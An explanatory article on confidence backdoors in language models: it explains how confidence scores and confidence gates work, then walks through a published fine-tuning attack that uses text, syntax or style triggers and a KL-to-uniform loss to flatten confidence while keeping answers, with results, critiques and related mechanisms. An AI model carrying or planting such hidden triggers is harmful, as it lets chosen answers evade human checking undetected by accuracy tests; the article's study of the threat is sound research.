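# Backdoors that change a language model's confidence but not its answers

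## How a language model's confidence is measured and used

A confidence backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a language model during training. When a chosen trigger (a phrase, a wording or a writing style) appears in the input, the model's confidence score changes but its answer doesn't. This score is a number read from the model that is meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Developers often use it to decide which answers go straight to the user and which cases go to a person or a more expensive model because the score is low. Anyone who can change the score can therefore choose which answers escape checking, and a test of accuracy won't detect the change.

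How much harm this can do depends on where the score comes from, and on how well it worked before anyone tampered with it.

### From next-token probabilities to a confidence score

An example exam question describes a 24-year-old woman with a fever, flank pain and burning when she urinates, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The options are A, kidney infection; B, kidney stone; C, appendicitis; D, ectopic pregnancy; E, "I don't know"; and F, "None of the above". The right answer is A. The six-option format follows *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, in which Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) added the last two options to every test question.

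A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get a confidence score, the evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:", takes the logits of the six option letters at that point, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the six logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

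$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$. Suppose A has a logit of 3.81 and the other five options have 0. Since $e^{3.81}$ is about 45, A has a probability of 45/50, or 0.90, and each of the others has 0.02. If A's lead shrinks to 0.22, its probability drops to 0.20 and the others rise to 0.16 each, but A is still the most likely option.

The simplest confidence score is the top probability, 0.90 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. Entropy uses the whole distribution and measures how spread out it is:

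$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

| Distribution | Option A | Each other option | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Flat | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.79 |

High entropy means low confidence. With six options, entropy can be at most ln 6, or about 1.79. The flat distribution's entropy is also 1.79 to two decimals, so the distribution is almost indistinguishable from a blind guess.

Whether the two distributions give the same answer depends on decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which is A in both distributions. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it gives A nine times in ten from the sharp distribution but only once in five from the flat one. Claims that a change did not affect the answer usually refer to greedy decoding.

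### Other confidence signals

A conformal prediction set expresses uncertainty as a list of answers. The evaluator runs the model on, for example, 1,000 questions with known answers and records 1 minus the probability of the right option for each one. For sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, the cutoff is the 901st smallest of these values. The set for a new question includes every option for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.85, an option needs a probability of at least 0.15, so the sharp distribution yields the set {A} and the flat one yields all six options. The 90% is an average over many questions, and it holds only if the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. Ye and colleagues found that a more accurate model sometimes produced larger sets, so set size is not a substitute for measuring accuracy.

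A developer can measure confidence without access to the model's probabilities by asking it the same question, say, ten times under sampled decoding and counting how many answers match. Counting is harder with free text, since "pyelonephritis" and "kidney infection" are the same diagnosis. Semantic entropy handles this by grouping the samples by meaning and computing entropy over the groups. The entropy is 0.61 if seven samples give an infection as the diagnosis and three give a stone, and zero if all ten have the same meaning, whether or not the answer is correct.

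The developer can also ask the model how confident it is, and the model writes "I am 80% sure". This stated confidence need not match the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either one can be reliable while the other is not. The wording around an answer also affects its token probability, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measures that probability for the same answers in three different prompt contexts.

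A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to predict whether the answer is right. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) applies its probe at the last token before the answer begins, early enough to withhold the answer. A verifier is a separate model that reads the question and the answer and judges whether the answer is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) examines a variant that takes less compute, in which the model checks its own work.

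### Calibration and ranking

Of all the answers with a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be right. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is calibration. The usual measure of how far a model misses it is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here is the calculation for a hundred invented answers:

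| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. Most of it comes from overconfidence in the highest-confidence group, where errors are most likely to go unchecked.

AUROC instead measures how often right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. The hundred answers in the table have an AUROC of 0.62,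 counting ties as half a win.

A model can score perfectly on either ECE or AUROC and poorly on the other. In the table, 72 of the 100 answers are right. If every answer gets a confidence of 0.72, ECE is zero, but AUROC is 0.5 because the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem. If every right answer instead gets 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, AUROC is a perfect 1, but ECE is about 0.27.

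Temperature scaling, the standard repair for poor calibration, does little to improve the ranking of answers by confidence. It divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, and a constant above 1 lowers every confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used a constant of 4.1 to bring GPT-4o's ECE down to 0.046 on four-option factual questions. GPT-4o's AUROC there was a strong 0.90, but the scaling contributed little to that because it barely reorders the answers. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), methods of this kind had competitive ECE but unsatisfactory AUROC. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar result for two open-weight models on medical exams. One constant removed most of the calibration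 error, but withholding low-confidence answers helped substantially only where the model was already accurate.

A low ECE in a vendor's documentation is therefore weak evidence that the score distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Vendors usually don't report an ECE at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

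### The confidence gate

A confidence gate is a rule that accepts an answer when its confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a person or a stronger model. Referral is also called abstention or deferral. With a threshold of 0.80, the kidney question passes the gate under the sharp distribution and goes to a doctor under the flat one, even though the answer is A both times.

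Of the hundred answers in the table, the same gate accepts the fifty in the top group and refers the other fifty. Ten of the accepted answers are wrong, so the error rate falls from 28% overall to 20% among accepted answers. However, 32 of the referred answers are right. Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction and judge it by both its coverage (the share of answers accepted) and the error rate among accepted answers.

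A threshold chosen by eye gives no guarantee about the error rate among accepted answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) use labelled cases to set the threshold. For each candidate, they compute the error rate among accepted answers, add a margin for chance, and keep the loosest threshold for which the total stays under a chosen limit. The margin can be large. If they test only one candidate threshold and 10 of the 500 labelled answers it accepts are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the upper limit at 95% certainty is 7.5% under the simpler of their two bounds and about 3.4% under the exact one. The guarantee assumes that the model stays fixed and that deployment cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A trigger that appears only in deployment would violate the second assumption.

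### How well gates work when nobody attacks them

The best recent result comes from *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and returns a diagnosis. The study ran the agent five times on each of 551 hospital cases and used the agreement between runs as the confidence score. At a threshold of 0.90, the system accepted its diagnoses in 272 cases, just under half, and referred the other 279 to a clinician. Three of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, compared with 49 of the referred ones. The clinician would still have to review the 230 referred cases that the agent had diagnosed correctly. Five runs also used about five times as many tokens as one.

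Token probability did worse in the same study, with an AUROC of 0.747 against 0.860 for agreement. When the researchers withheld the patient's history, so that the simulated patient could give unreliable testimony, overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, but token probability did not, and for pneumonia cases it rose as accuracy fell.

The same confidence threshold can let through far more errors from one model than from another. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 decision models, which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of free text, on 1,273 exam questions. At a probability of 0.90 or more, the model JEV was wrong on 15 of 877 answers (1.71%) and Solar Decide Flash on 96 of 752 (12.77%). Such differences can't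 be seen from the probabilities alone. In their highest-probability groups of answers, JEV and a third model, Solar Decide, both averaged about 0.98, but JEV was 98% accurate and Solar Decide 89%. Some models' probabilities also change when the same request is repeated. JEV returned exactly the same probability for its chosen answer in all three runs on only 45% of questions. Freyer and colleagues give the example of an unchanged answer that scores 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in another, so a system with a threshold of 0.90 would accept it in only one of the two runs.

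A gate based on the model's confidence cannot catch an error the model makes with full confidence. Phillips and colleagues call such answers "confidently wrong" and found many among the zero-entropy answers of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. When Ministral 8B, another small model, answered biomedical questions, entropy-based gates could not reduce the error rate to 15% without refusing nearly every question, though adding a probe helped. Every signal performed worse on harder medical questions, where the four models tested got only 17% to 23% right.

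Larger models have the same problem. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, measured how often all the samples behind a false answer shared one meaning, which forces semantic entropy to zero. The share ranged from 39% on one benchmark to 99% on another. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven benchmarks, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Agreement worked well in the clinical study, though, plausibly because a long chain of questions and tests gives an unsure model more chances to diverge between runs than a short factual answer does.

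Cascades also use confidence. A small, cheap model answers first, and a larger, more expensive one takes over when the small model's confidence is low. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this for grading schoolwork. With Claude Haiku as the small model, the cascade matched the large model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost. Gemini Lite's confidence was nearly the same for every case, so it did not show which cases to pass to the large model. Another 2026 study, *Do small language models know what they don't know?*, found that token entropy in its small models was near zero for right and wrong answers alike, so an entropy threshold could not separate them.

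Stated confidence has been unreliable in medicine. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) examines why it fails as a way to decide whether a model should answer or defer on brain MRI scans. The paper cites audits in which models' average confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. When a model does defer, the outcome also depends on the clinician who takes the case. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians with no model.

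Some systems let the model itself decide whether to answer. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option of not answering, it declined 56.6% of questions, switching from declining to answering at a confidence of about 77%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, a modest gain given that it skipped more than half the questions, all of which had a correct option.

### Fine-tuning and ordinary backdoors

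Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a task. It is also the simplest way to plant an ordinary backdoor. The attacker inserts a trigger into some of the training examples and changes their labels to the answer the attacker wants. The other examples stay clean, so the model learns to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. On the kidney question, such a model picks A without the trigger and, say, D with it.

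That kind of backdoor can be detected by testing the model on inputs that contain the trigger, because its accuracy on them falls sharply. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that avoids this drop by making the probabilities of the options more even while keeping A the most probable.

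## How a trigger can flatten a model's confidence and leave its answers alone

In July 2024, Zeng and colleagues published what appears to be the first experiment to plant a confidence backdoor in a language model. The idea of damaging confidence while sparing accuracy is older. In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made image classifiers more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, with no loss of accuracy. Their attack altered the images, whereas Zeng and colleagues altered the model so that a trigger in an otherwise ordinary question would distort its confidence.

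### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this experiment fine-tunes the model, which requires access to its weights. The weights were public for all four models in the study. The attacker picks the training questions, puts the trigger into some of them, and chooses the loss function, the formula that scores the model's output during training and so determines what the model learns. To activate the backdoor when the model is in use, someone or something must put the trigger into the input.

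*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) classifies the attack as gray-box, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge of a system or partial control over it. That label seems to understate the access needed during training, because the attacker has to change the loss function, and someone who can only add a few examples to another company's training data can't do that.

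Zeng and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger. A text trigger is a fixed string added to the prompt, a syntax trigger is a particular sentence construction, and a style trigger is a particular manner of writing. They produced the style trigger by having GPT-4 rewrite the text before the question in a distinctive literary style. A filter can look for an odd string, but syntax and style triggers are much harder to detect because every word may be ordinary. A user could also conceivably set one off by accident.

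The fine-tuning used only 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with the trigger. The questions follow the six-option format that Ye and colleagues' benchmark uses for exam questions, reading comprehension, common-sense completion, dialogue and summarisation.

### What the training aims at

The loss function has two parts. One is a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over the options is from the uniform distribution, which gives each of the six options a probability of 1/6. Reducing it flattens the model's probabilities on triggered questions. The other part is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a model to give a particular answer. It equals minus the logarithm of that answer's probability, so it shrinks as the answer becomes more likely. A constant, λ, sets the weight of the KL divergence.

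The paper is ambiguous about whether the cross-entropy term covers the triggered questions or only the clean ones. If it covers only the clean ones, nothing in the loss preserves the model's answer when the trigger is present. Ideally, training would then give all six options exactly equal probability on triggered questions, and greedy decoding would pick whichever option was slightly ahead because of tiny remaining differences.

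An appendix to the paper by Zeng and colleagues points to the protective reading. It says that their code replaces the cross-entropy with a KL divergence, whose target gives the correct answer slightly more probability than the other options, which are all equal. The two-part loss leads to the same kind of distribution if the cross-entropy does cover triggered questions. The calculation below is not in their paper.

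Let $K$ be the number of options, $p_i$ the probability of option $i$, and $a$ the answer to keep. Apart from a constant, the loss on a triggered question is

$$L = -\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i} \ln p_i \;-\; \ln p_a$$

The first term comes from the KL divergence and treats all options alike. The second is the cross-entropy and favours only the kept answer. Collecting the terms gives the kept answer a weight of λ/K + 1 and every other option a weight of λ/K, and the weights add up to λ + 1. A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when each probability is in proportion to its weight, so the training aims at

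$$p_a = \frac{\lambda/K + 1}{\lambda + 1}, \qquad p_{\text{other}} = \frac{\lambda/K}{\lambda + 1}$$

The kept answer's lead over each of the others is 1/(λ + 1). With six options:

| λ | Kept answer | Each other option | Lead | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.77 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.79 |

The last row is the flat distribution from the kidney question. The lead never reaches zero, however large λ gets, so in theory an attacker can bring confidence arbitrarily close to that of a blind guess without changing the greedy answer. KL divergence isn't symmetric, but swapping its two distributions makes little difference here. The kept answer ends up at 0.55 instead of 0.583 for λ = 1, and at 0.24 instead of 0.25 for λ = 9.

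A real model only approximates these targets, especially on questions it has never seen. A flatter target leaves less room for error before the answer changes. For the kidney question, A leads by 3.81 logits in the sharp distribution but by only 0.22 at λ = 24, so any error that reduces the lead by more than 0.22 changes the answer. An attacker who wants a larger effect on confidence therefore has to accept a greater risk of changing the answer.

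It is also unclear which answer the training keeps. The appendix refers to the correct answer, but the paper's main claim is that the model's own top choice stays the same. The two differ when the clean model gets a question wrong. Making the correct answer the top choice would then change the model's answer, and the result would no longer be a confidence backdoor in the strict sense.

### Results on four models

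The test covered LLaMa3-8B, QWen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered questions on which entropy rose. Besides testing the three triggers, Zeng and colleagues checked whether the text trigger still worked when the prompt was changed to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and on questions from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Text | Syntax | Style | Text, changed prompt | Text, medical questions |
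|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| QWen2-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.8% | 57.2% |
| Yi-34B | 97.2% | 96.4% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 93.5% |

In their abstract, Zeng and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate for all three triggers in four models. Their detailed results show this for only three of the models. The rate for Yi-34B, the largest, is a few percentage points lower, which hardly weakens the finding.

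The last two columns matter more for a real deployment, because an attacker usually can't know how the victim will phrase a prompt or what subject the questions will be about. The backdoor carried over to both changes almost intact in three of the models, but not in Mistral-7B, where the medical figure is worse than it looks. A trigger with no systematic effect would still shift the probabilities a little and raise entropy on roughly half the questions, so a failed backdoor would have an ASR of about 50%, not 0%. If the trigger reliably worked on some share of the questions and left the rest to chance, an ASR of 76.8% would mean that it worked on about 54% of them, and 57.2% would mean about 14%.

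The right control would be to give the untouched model the same triggered questions and count how often its entropy rises. This control matters most for the style trigger, since Ye and colleagues found that models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and an untouched model may well be less confident when the instructions are written in strange prose. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* lists no baseline for the attack. The results at or near 100% are still strong evidence that the backdoor works, because strange prose alone is very unlikely to raise entropy on every question, but the 57.2% result is weak evidence.

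The three defences that Zeng and colleagues tried on Mistral-7B had only a limited effect.

### Did the answers stay the same?

Zeng and colleagues report accuracy with and without the backdoor for every condition. These are the differences, in percentage points:

| Model | Text | Syntax | Style | Text, changed prompt | Text, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa3-8B | +1.6 | −1.2 | +1.6 | +1.4 | −3.5 |
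| QWen2-7B | −6.8 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −5.4 | −14.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −11.2 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −5.4 | −2.1 |
| Yi-34B | +3.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −3.6 |

The claim that a trigger leaves answers alone holds up well for the syntax and style triggers, which moved accuracy by no more than two points in any model. With the text trigger, it holds for only two of the four models. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 63.4%, and QWen2-7B's accuracy on medical questions fell from 63.8% to 49%. The accuracies on general questions are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits a test set of 500 questions. In a test of that size, chance could easily explain a change of two or three points, but not Mistral-7B's 11-point drop.

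A narrow lead is a plausible cause, since a model that has learned to put its answer barely ahead of five others will sometimes get the order wrong. But that doesn't explain why the syntax and style triggers didn't have this problem, and the published results don't explain it either.

The table's "without backdoor" column is also not entirely clear. For Mistral-7B, it gives an accuracy of 74.6%, 72.8% or 70.6% depending on the trigger. The original model would score the same each time on the same questions without the trigger, so the column probably shows each backdoored model's accuracy on those questions. If so, the table measures the effect of the trigger but not any harm from the fine-tuning itself.

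Accuracy is an indirect way to check that answers haven't changed. If the trigger turned 30 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy would be the same, but 60 answers would be different. Even the small gains in the table mean that some answers changed, if both columns come from the same questions. The direct measure is the share of questions on which the model picks the same option with and without the trigger. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard for their attack on models that answer questions about images. They regenerated the whole answer after each attack and excluded every item whose new answer didn't match the original byte for byte. This removed at most 1.3% of the items for any model and benchmark.

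### What a success rate of 100% leaves out

Any rise in entropy counts as a success, however small. If the top option in the kidney question drops from 0.90 to 0.89 and the other five share the difference, entropy rises from 0.49 to 0.52 and the attack succeeds, but a confidence gate with a threshold of 0.80 still accepts the answer. If the top option drops to 0.20, the attack also counts as one success, but the gate sends the case to a doctor. An ASR of 100% is therefore possible whether the gate accepts every answer or sends every case to a doctor.

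Zeng and colleagues don't report ECE, AUROC or the effect on a gate, but the targets derived above can be used to estimate the first two. LLaMa3-8B was right on 64.2% of questions with the text trigger. If training reached the λ = 9 target exactly, every answer would have a confidence of 0.25 and ECE would be 0.39, which is very poor. At the λ = 1 target, every answer would have a confidence of 0.583 and ECE would be only 0.06. Many models without a backdoor do worse. AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases, as it is for any score that is the same for every answer. An auditor who somehow had the trigger but measured only ECE might therefore conclude that the λ = 1 model had nothing wrong with it.

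The harm depends just as much on the gate's threshold. A threshold of 0.50 would let through every answer at λ = 1 and none at λ = 9. To judge the harm, a developer would need to know what share of answers the gate, at the threshold in use, accepts without the trigger but refers with it.

Besides entropy, the paper uses conformal prediction sets, with two ways of scoring the options. Under the simpler one, already applied to the kidney question, flattening can make the set larger or smaller. The four models answer roughly 60% to 75% of the general questions correctly, so the cutoff has to be loose to keep the right answer in the set 90% of the time, and a flat distribution then gives sets with most or all of the six options. A far more accurate model would have a tight cutoff. If an option needed a probability of 0.50 to get in, a flat distribution with a top probability of 0.20 would produce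 an empty set, and software that treats a small set as a sign of confidence would wrongly treat the model as confident. The other rule scores each option by adding its probability to those of all options at least as likely. The top option in the flat distribution then scores only 0.20, so it stays in the set under any cutoff of 0.20 or more.

### Lower confidence only, and multiple choice only

All the attacks in the study flattened the distribution. This makes a gate refer more cases, which takes time and money but doesn't let any additional wrong answers through. An attack that raised confidence on wrong answers would be more worrying, but Zeng and colleagues did not try one. They do describe the target as a distribution that the attacker chooses in advance, so in principle the same kind of training could sharpen the probabilities instead. The attacker wouldn't need to know which answers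 are wrong, because raising confidence on all triggered questions would get the wrong answers past the gate too. How well this would work, and how it would affect the answers, is untested for this backdoor.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues moved confidence in both directions and measured the effect on a gate that accepts answers above a confidence threshold. They set the threshold so that the gate accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The backdoor experiment lacks a figure like this, and this one can't substitute for it because their attacker makes small changes to each image, with full access to the model, and plants nothing during training.

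The restriction to multiple choice also matters in practice. Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that in models trained to follow instructions, the first-token probabilities of the option letters can diverge from the probabilities of later tokens, so the most probable letter may not be the answer the model goes on to write. They regard free text as an open problem for the attack, partly because uncertainty has no settled definition there, and variation between answers can be a sign of creativity as much as of doubt. They also conclude more broadly that evaluation should rely less on multiple choice and look more like real use. The experiment shows that training can change confidence separately from the answer in one simple setting, but it gives no estimate of how large the effect would be in a system that gates free-text answers by confidence.

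### No replication on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The four models in the original date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work in August 2026, cite Zeng and colleagues for a training-time backdoor on multiple-choice distributions and mention no follow-up. A month later, in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) referred to "a small body of work" on manipulating a model's apparent uncertainty and cited two papers besides Zeng and colleagues'. The closer of the two is *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025). It tests a different kind of attack, which uses the prompt to manipulate the confidence a model states in words and often changes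 the answer too.

Nothing in the loss function is specific to older models. Anyone who can fine-tune a current open-weight model could use it, and it would be surprising if the attack failed altogether on simple multiple-choice questions. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to predict. The trigger would have to act through hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the only hint of whether it would work comes from the changed prompt, which made no difference to ASR in two of the older models but reduced Mistral-7B's successes by almost a quarter. Biéchy and colleagues also found that current reasoning models vary little from one sample to the next, which they attribute to reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested whether 2,000 examples would be enough to flatten such a model's confidence, or whether its answers would stay the same if they did.

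## Why a model's confidence can be changed separately from its answer

Under greedy decoding, a model's answer depends only on which option has the highest probability. With six options, A can remain the answer at any confidence from just over 0.17 to just under 1. A confidence backdoor moves the confidence within that range without changing the answer. The evidence is much less certain on how easily this can be done in a real network.

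### The answer fixes only the ranking

Suppose a model gives options A to F the logits 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Dividing all six by a temperature before the softmax gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | E | F | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.233 | 0.086 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 1.02 |
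| 8 | 0.285 | 0.222 | 0.173 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 1.71 |

The options are in the same order in every row (the zeros are very small numbers). Dividing two logits by the same positive constant never changes which is larger, and the softmax preserves their order. Greedy accuracy depends only on the top option, so it is identical at all four temperatures, and no accuracy test of any size can detect the difference. A gate with a threshold of 0.80, however, accepts the answer in the first two rows and refers it in the last two.

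Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question, but it can change the order of questions by confidence. Kumaran and colleagues state that it preserves both orders, which is always true only when each question has two options. For example, two questions might each have six options. In the first, the top option leads one rival by 1 logit and the other four by 20. In the second, the top option leads all five rivals by 3 logits. At temperature 1, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.80. At temperature 4, they are 0.55 and 0.30, so the first question now has the higher confidence.

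### Systems that sample their answers

If a system samples its answers, flattening damages them as well as the confidence score. At the λ = 9 target, the top option, A, has a probability of 0.25, so an answer sampled at temperature 1 differs from A three times in four. LLaMa3-8B's accuracy with the text trigger would fall from 64.2% to about 21%, barely better than guessing. An accuracy test that included the trigger would therefore expose the backdoor.

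Common precautions help only partly. Sampling at temperature 0.7 raises A's probability only from 0.25 to 0.29. Taking the most common answer among many samples works slowly. With a hundred samples, A would still fail to come first about one time in six. Small changes compound in longer text. If the top token has a probability of 0.999 at every step, a 200-token sampled answer matches the greedy one word for word 82% of the time. At 0.99, it matches only 13% of the time, although different wording can have the same meaning.

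By contrast, raising confidence makes sampled answers agree more with the greedy one, even when it is wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers that unattacked chat models had given with at least 95% confidence, then sampled each question ten more times at temperature 0.7. For 68.4% of these errors, the samples kept repeating the same false answer. Repeated sampling would therefore probably be a weak check on a backdoor that raised confidence.

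### Changing the logits in one region only

Temperature affects every question, whereas an attacker wants to affect only some of them. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, proved that this is possible in principle for simple feed-forward networks. Their Lemma 4.1 starts with any such network $f$ that turns a list of numbers, such as a loan applicant's age and income, into logits. The attacker picks a lower and an upper bound for some of those numbers, which defines a box-shaped region $S$. An altered network $f'$ then exists with

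$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) + c & \text{if } x \text{ is in } S \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a list of constants, one for each option and none of them negative.

The proof constructs the network by hand. Added neurons check whether a number is above its lower bound and below its upper bound, and another neuron gives a positive signal only if both are true. Later layers carry this signal to the output, where the output weights turn it into $c$. A network of this type can't jump in value at the border of the region, so the added amount has to rise gradually across a strip just inside it. The attacker can make this strip as thin as they like.

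Ruling out negative constants doesn't limit the attacker. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the softmax, so adding 3 to options B to F is equivalent to subtracting 3 from A. What matters for the answer is the size of its lead. If the original answer is $a$ and $z$ stands for the original logits, the answer survives when, for every other option $j$,

$$c_j - c_a < z_a - z_j$$

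For the kidney question, A leads by 3.81. Adding 3.59 to each of the other options reduces the lead to 0.22 and A's confidence from 0.90 to 0.20, but A remains the answer. The same constants would change the answer to a question in the same region on which A leads by only 2. For a question in the region on which C leads all the others by 3.81, they would keep C ahead and raise its confidence slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92. One set of constants therefore works well only where the questions share an answer and have similar leads. Raising confidence is easier, since adding to the leading option can't change the answer.

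Finer control takes more neurons, and Rabanser and colleagues call the construction cumbersome in practice. They therefore trained small classifiers to do something similar. Outside the chosen region, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Inside it, a KL divergence pulls the probabilities towards a nearly flat target in which the correct option leads each of the others by ε. With ε = 1/(λ + 1), this is the same target as the one derived earlier for the language-model backdoor. The table gives accuracy inside the region, in per cent:

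| Region | Options | Original | Lead of 0.10 to 0.20 | No lead | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of one class of synthetic points | 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| Willows, in image classification | 20 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| White men's faces, in age estimation | 12 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Some loan applicants, in predicting repayment | 2 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
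| Married professionals, in predicting income | 2 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

Giving one option a small lead in the target preserved accuracy in all five cases, and without that lead accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. This result also helps clarify the ambiguous loss function of Zeng and colleagues. If nothing in their training had favoured one option on triggered questions, accuracy on those questions should have dropped to about 17%. It stayed at roughly 60% or more on general questions, so the training almost certainly did favour one option.

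The trained version was less precise than the lemma. For the image classifier, ECE on the whole test set rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Willows made up only 1% of the images and could have added at most 0.01 to ECE, so most of the rise must have come from other images, unless Rabanser and colleagues calculated ECE in an unusual way. They say that confidence also falls for inputs just outside a region, because a trained network's output varies smoothly.

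The lemma doesn't directly apply to language models. It doesn't cover the transformer networks used in current language models, or regions defined by a phrase or writing style. It also doesn't show that training would find such a solution.

### Entropy neurons

Language models have parts that change confidence with little effect on the ranking of possible next tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how one such part, the entropy neuron, works.

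At the last step, the model has an activation vector $h$. A normalisation step, LayerNorm, rescales this vector by dividing it by a measure of its size, $s(h)$. The unembedding matrix $W$ then turns the result into logits. Leaving out LayerNorm's smaller adjustments,

$$z = \frac{W h}{s(h)}$$

An entropy neuron adds a vector $n$ in a direction that $W$ almost ignores, so $Wn$ is close to zero. The logits become

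$$z' = \frac{W(h+n)}{s(h+n)} \approx \frac{W h}{s(h+n)}$$

A larger $n$ barely changes the numerator but increases the divisor, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor, as a higher temperature would. For example, if $n$ is as long as $h$ and at right angles to it, the logits shrink by a factor of about 1.4.

To check this, Stolfo and colleagues held individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor frozen. Freezing it didn't significantly change the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons. They also gave the model passages in which the same 100 tokens appeared twice, which makes the second half easy to predict. Limiting one neuron to its average activation from the first half cut the entropy of the model's predictions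 in the second half by up to 70%. That neuron normally makes the model less certain, which reduces the loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

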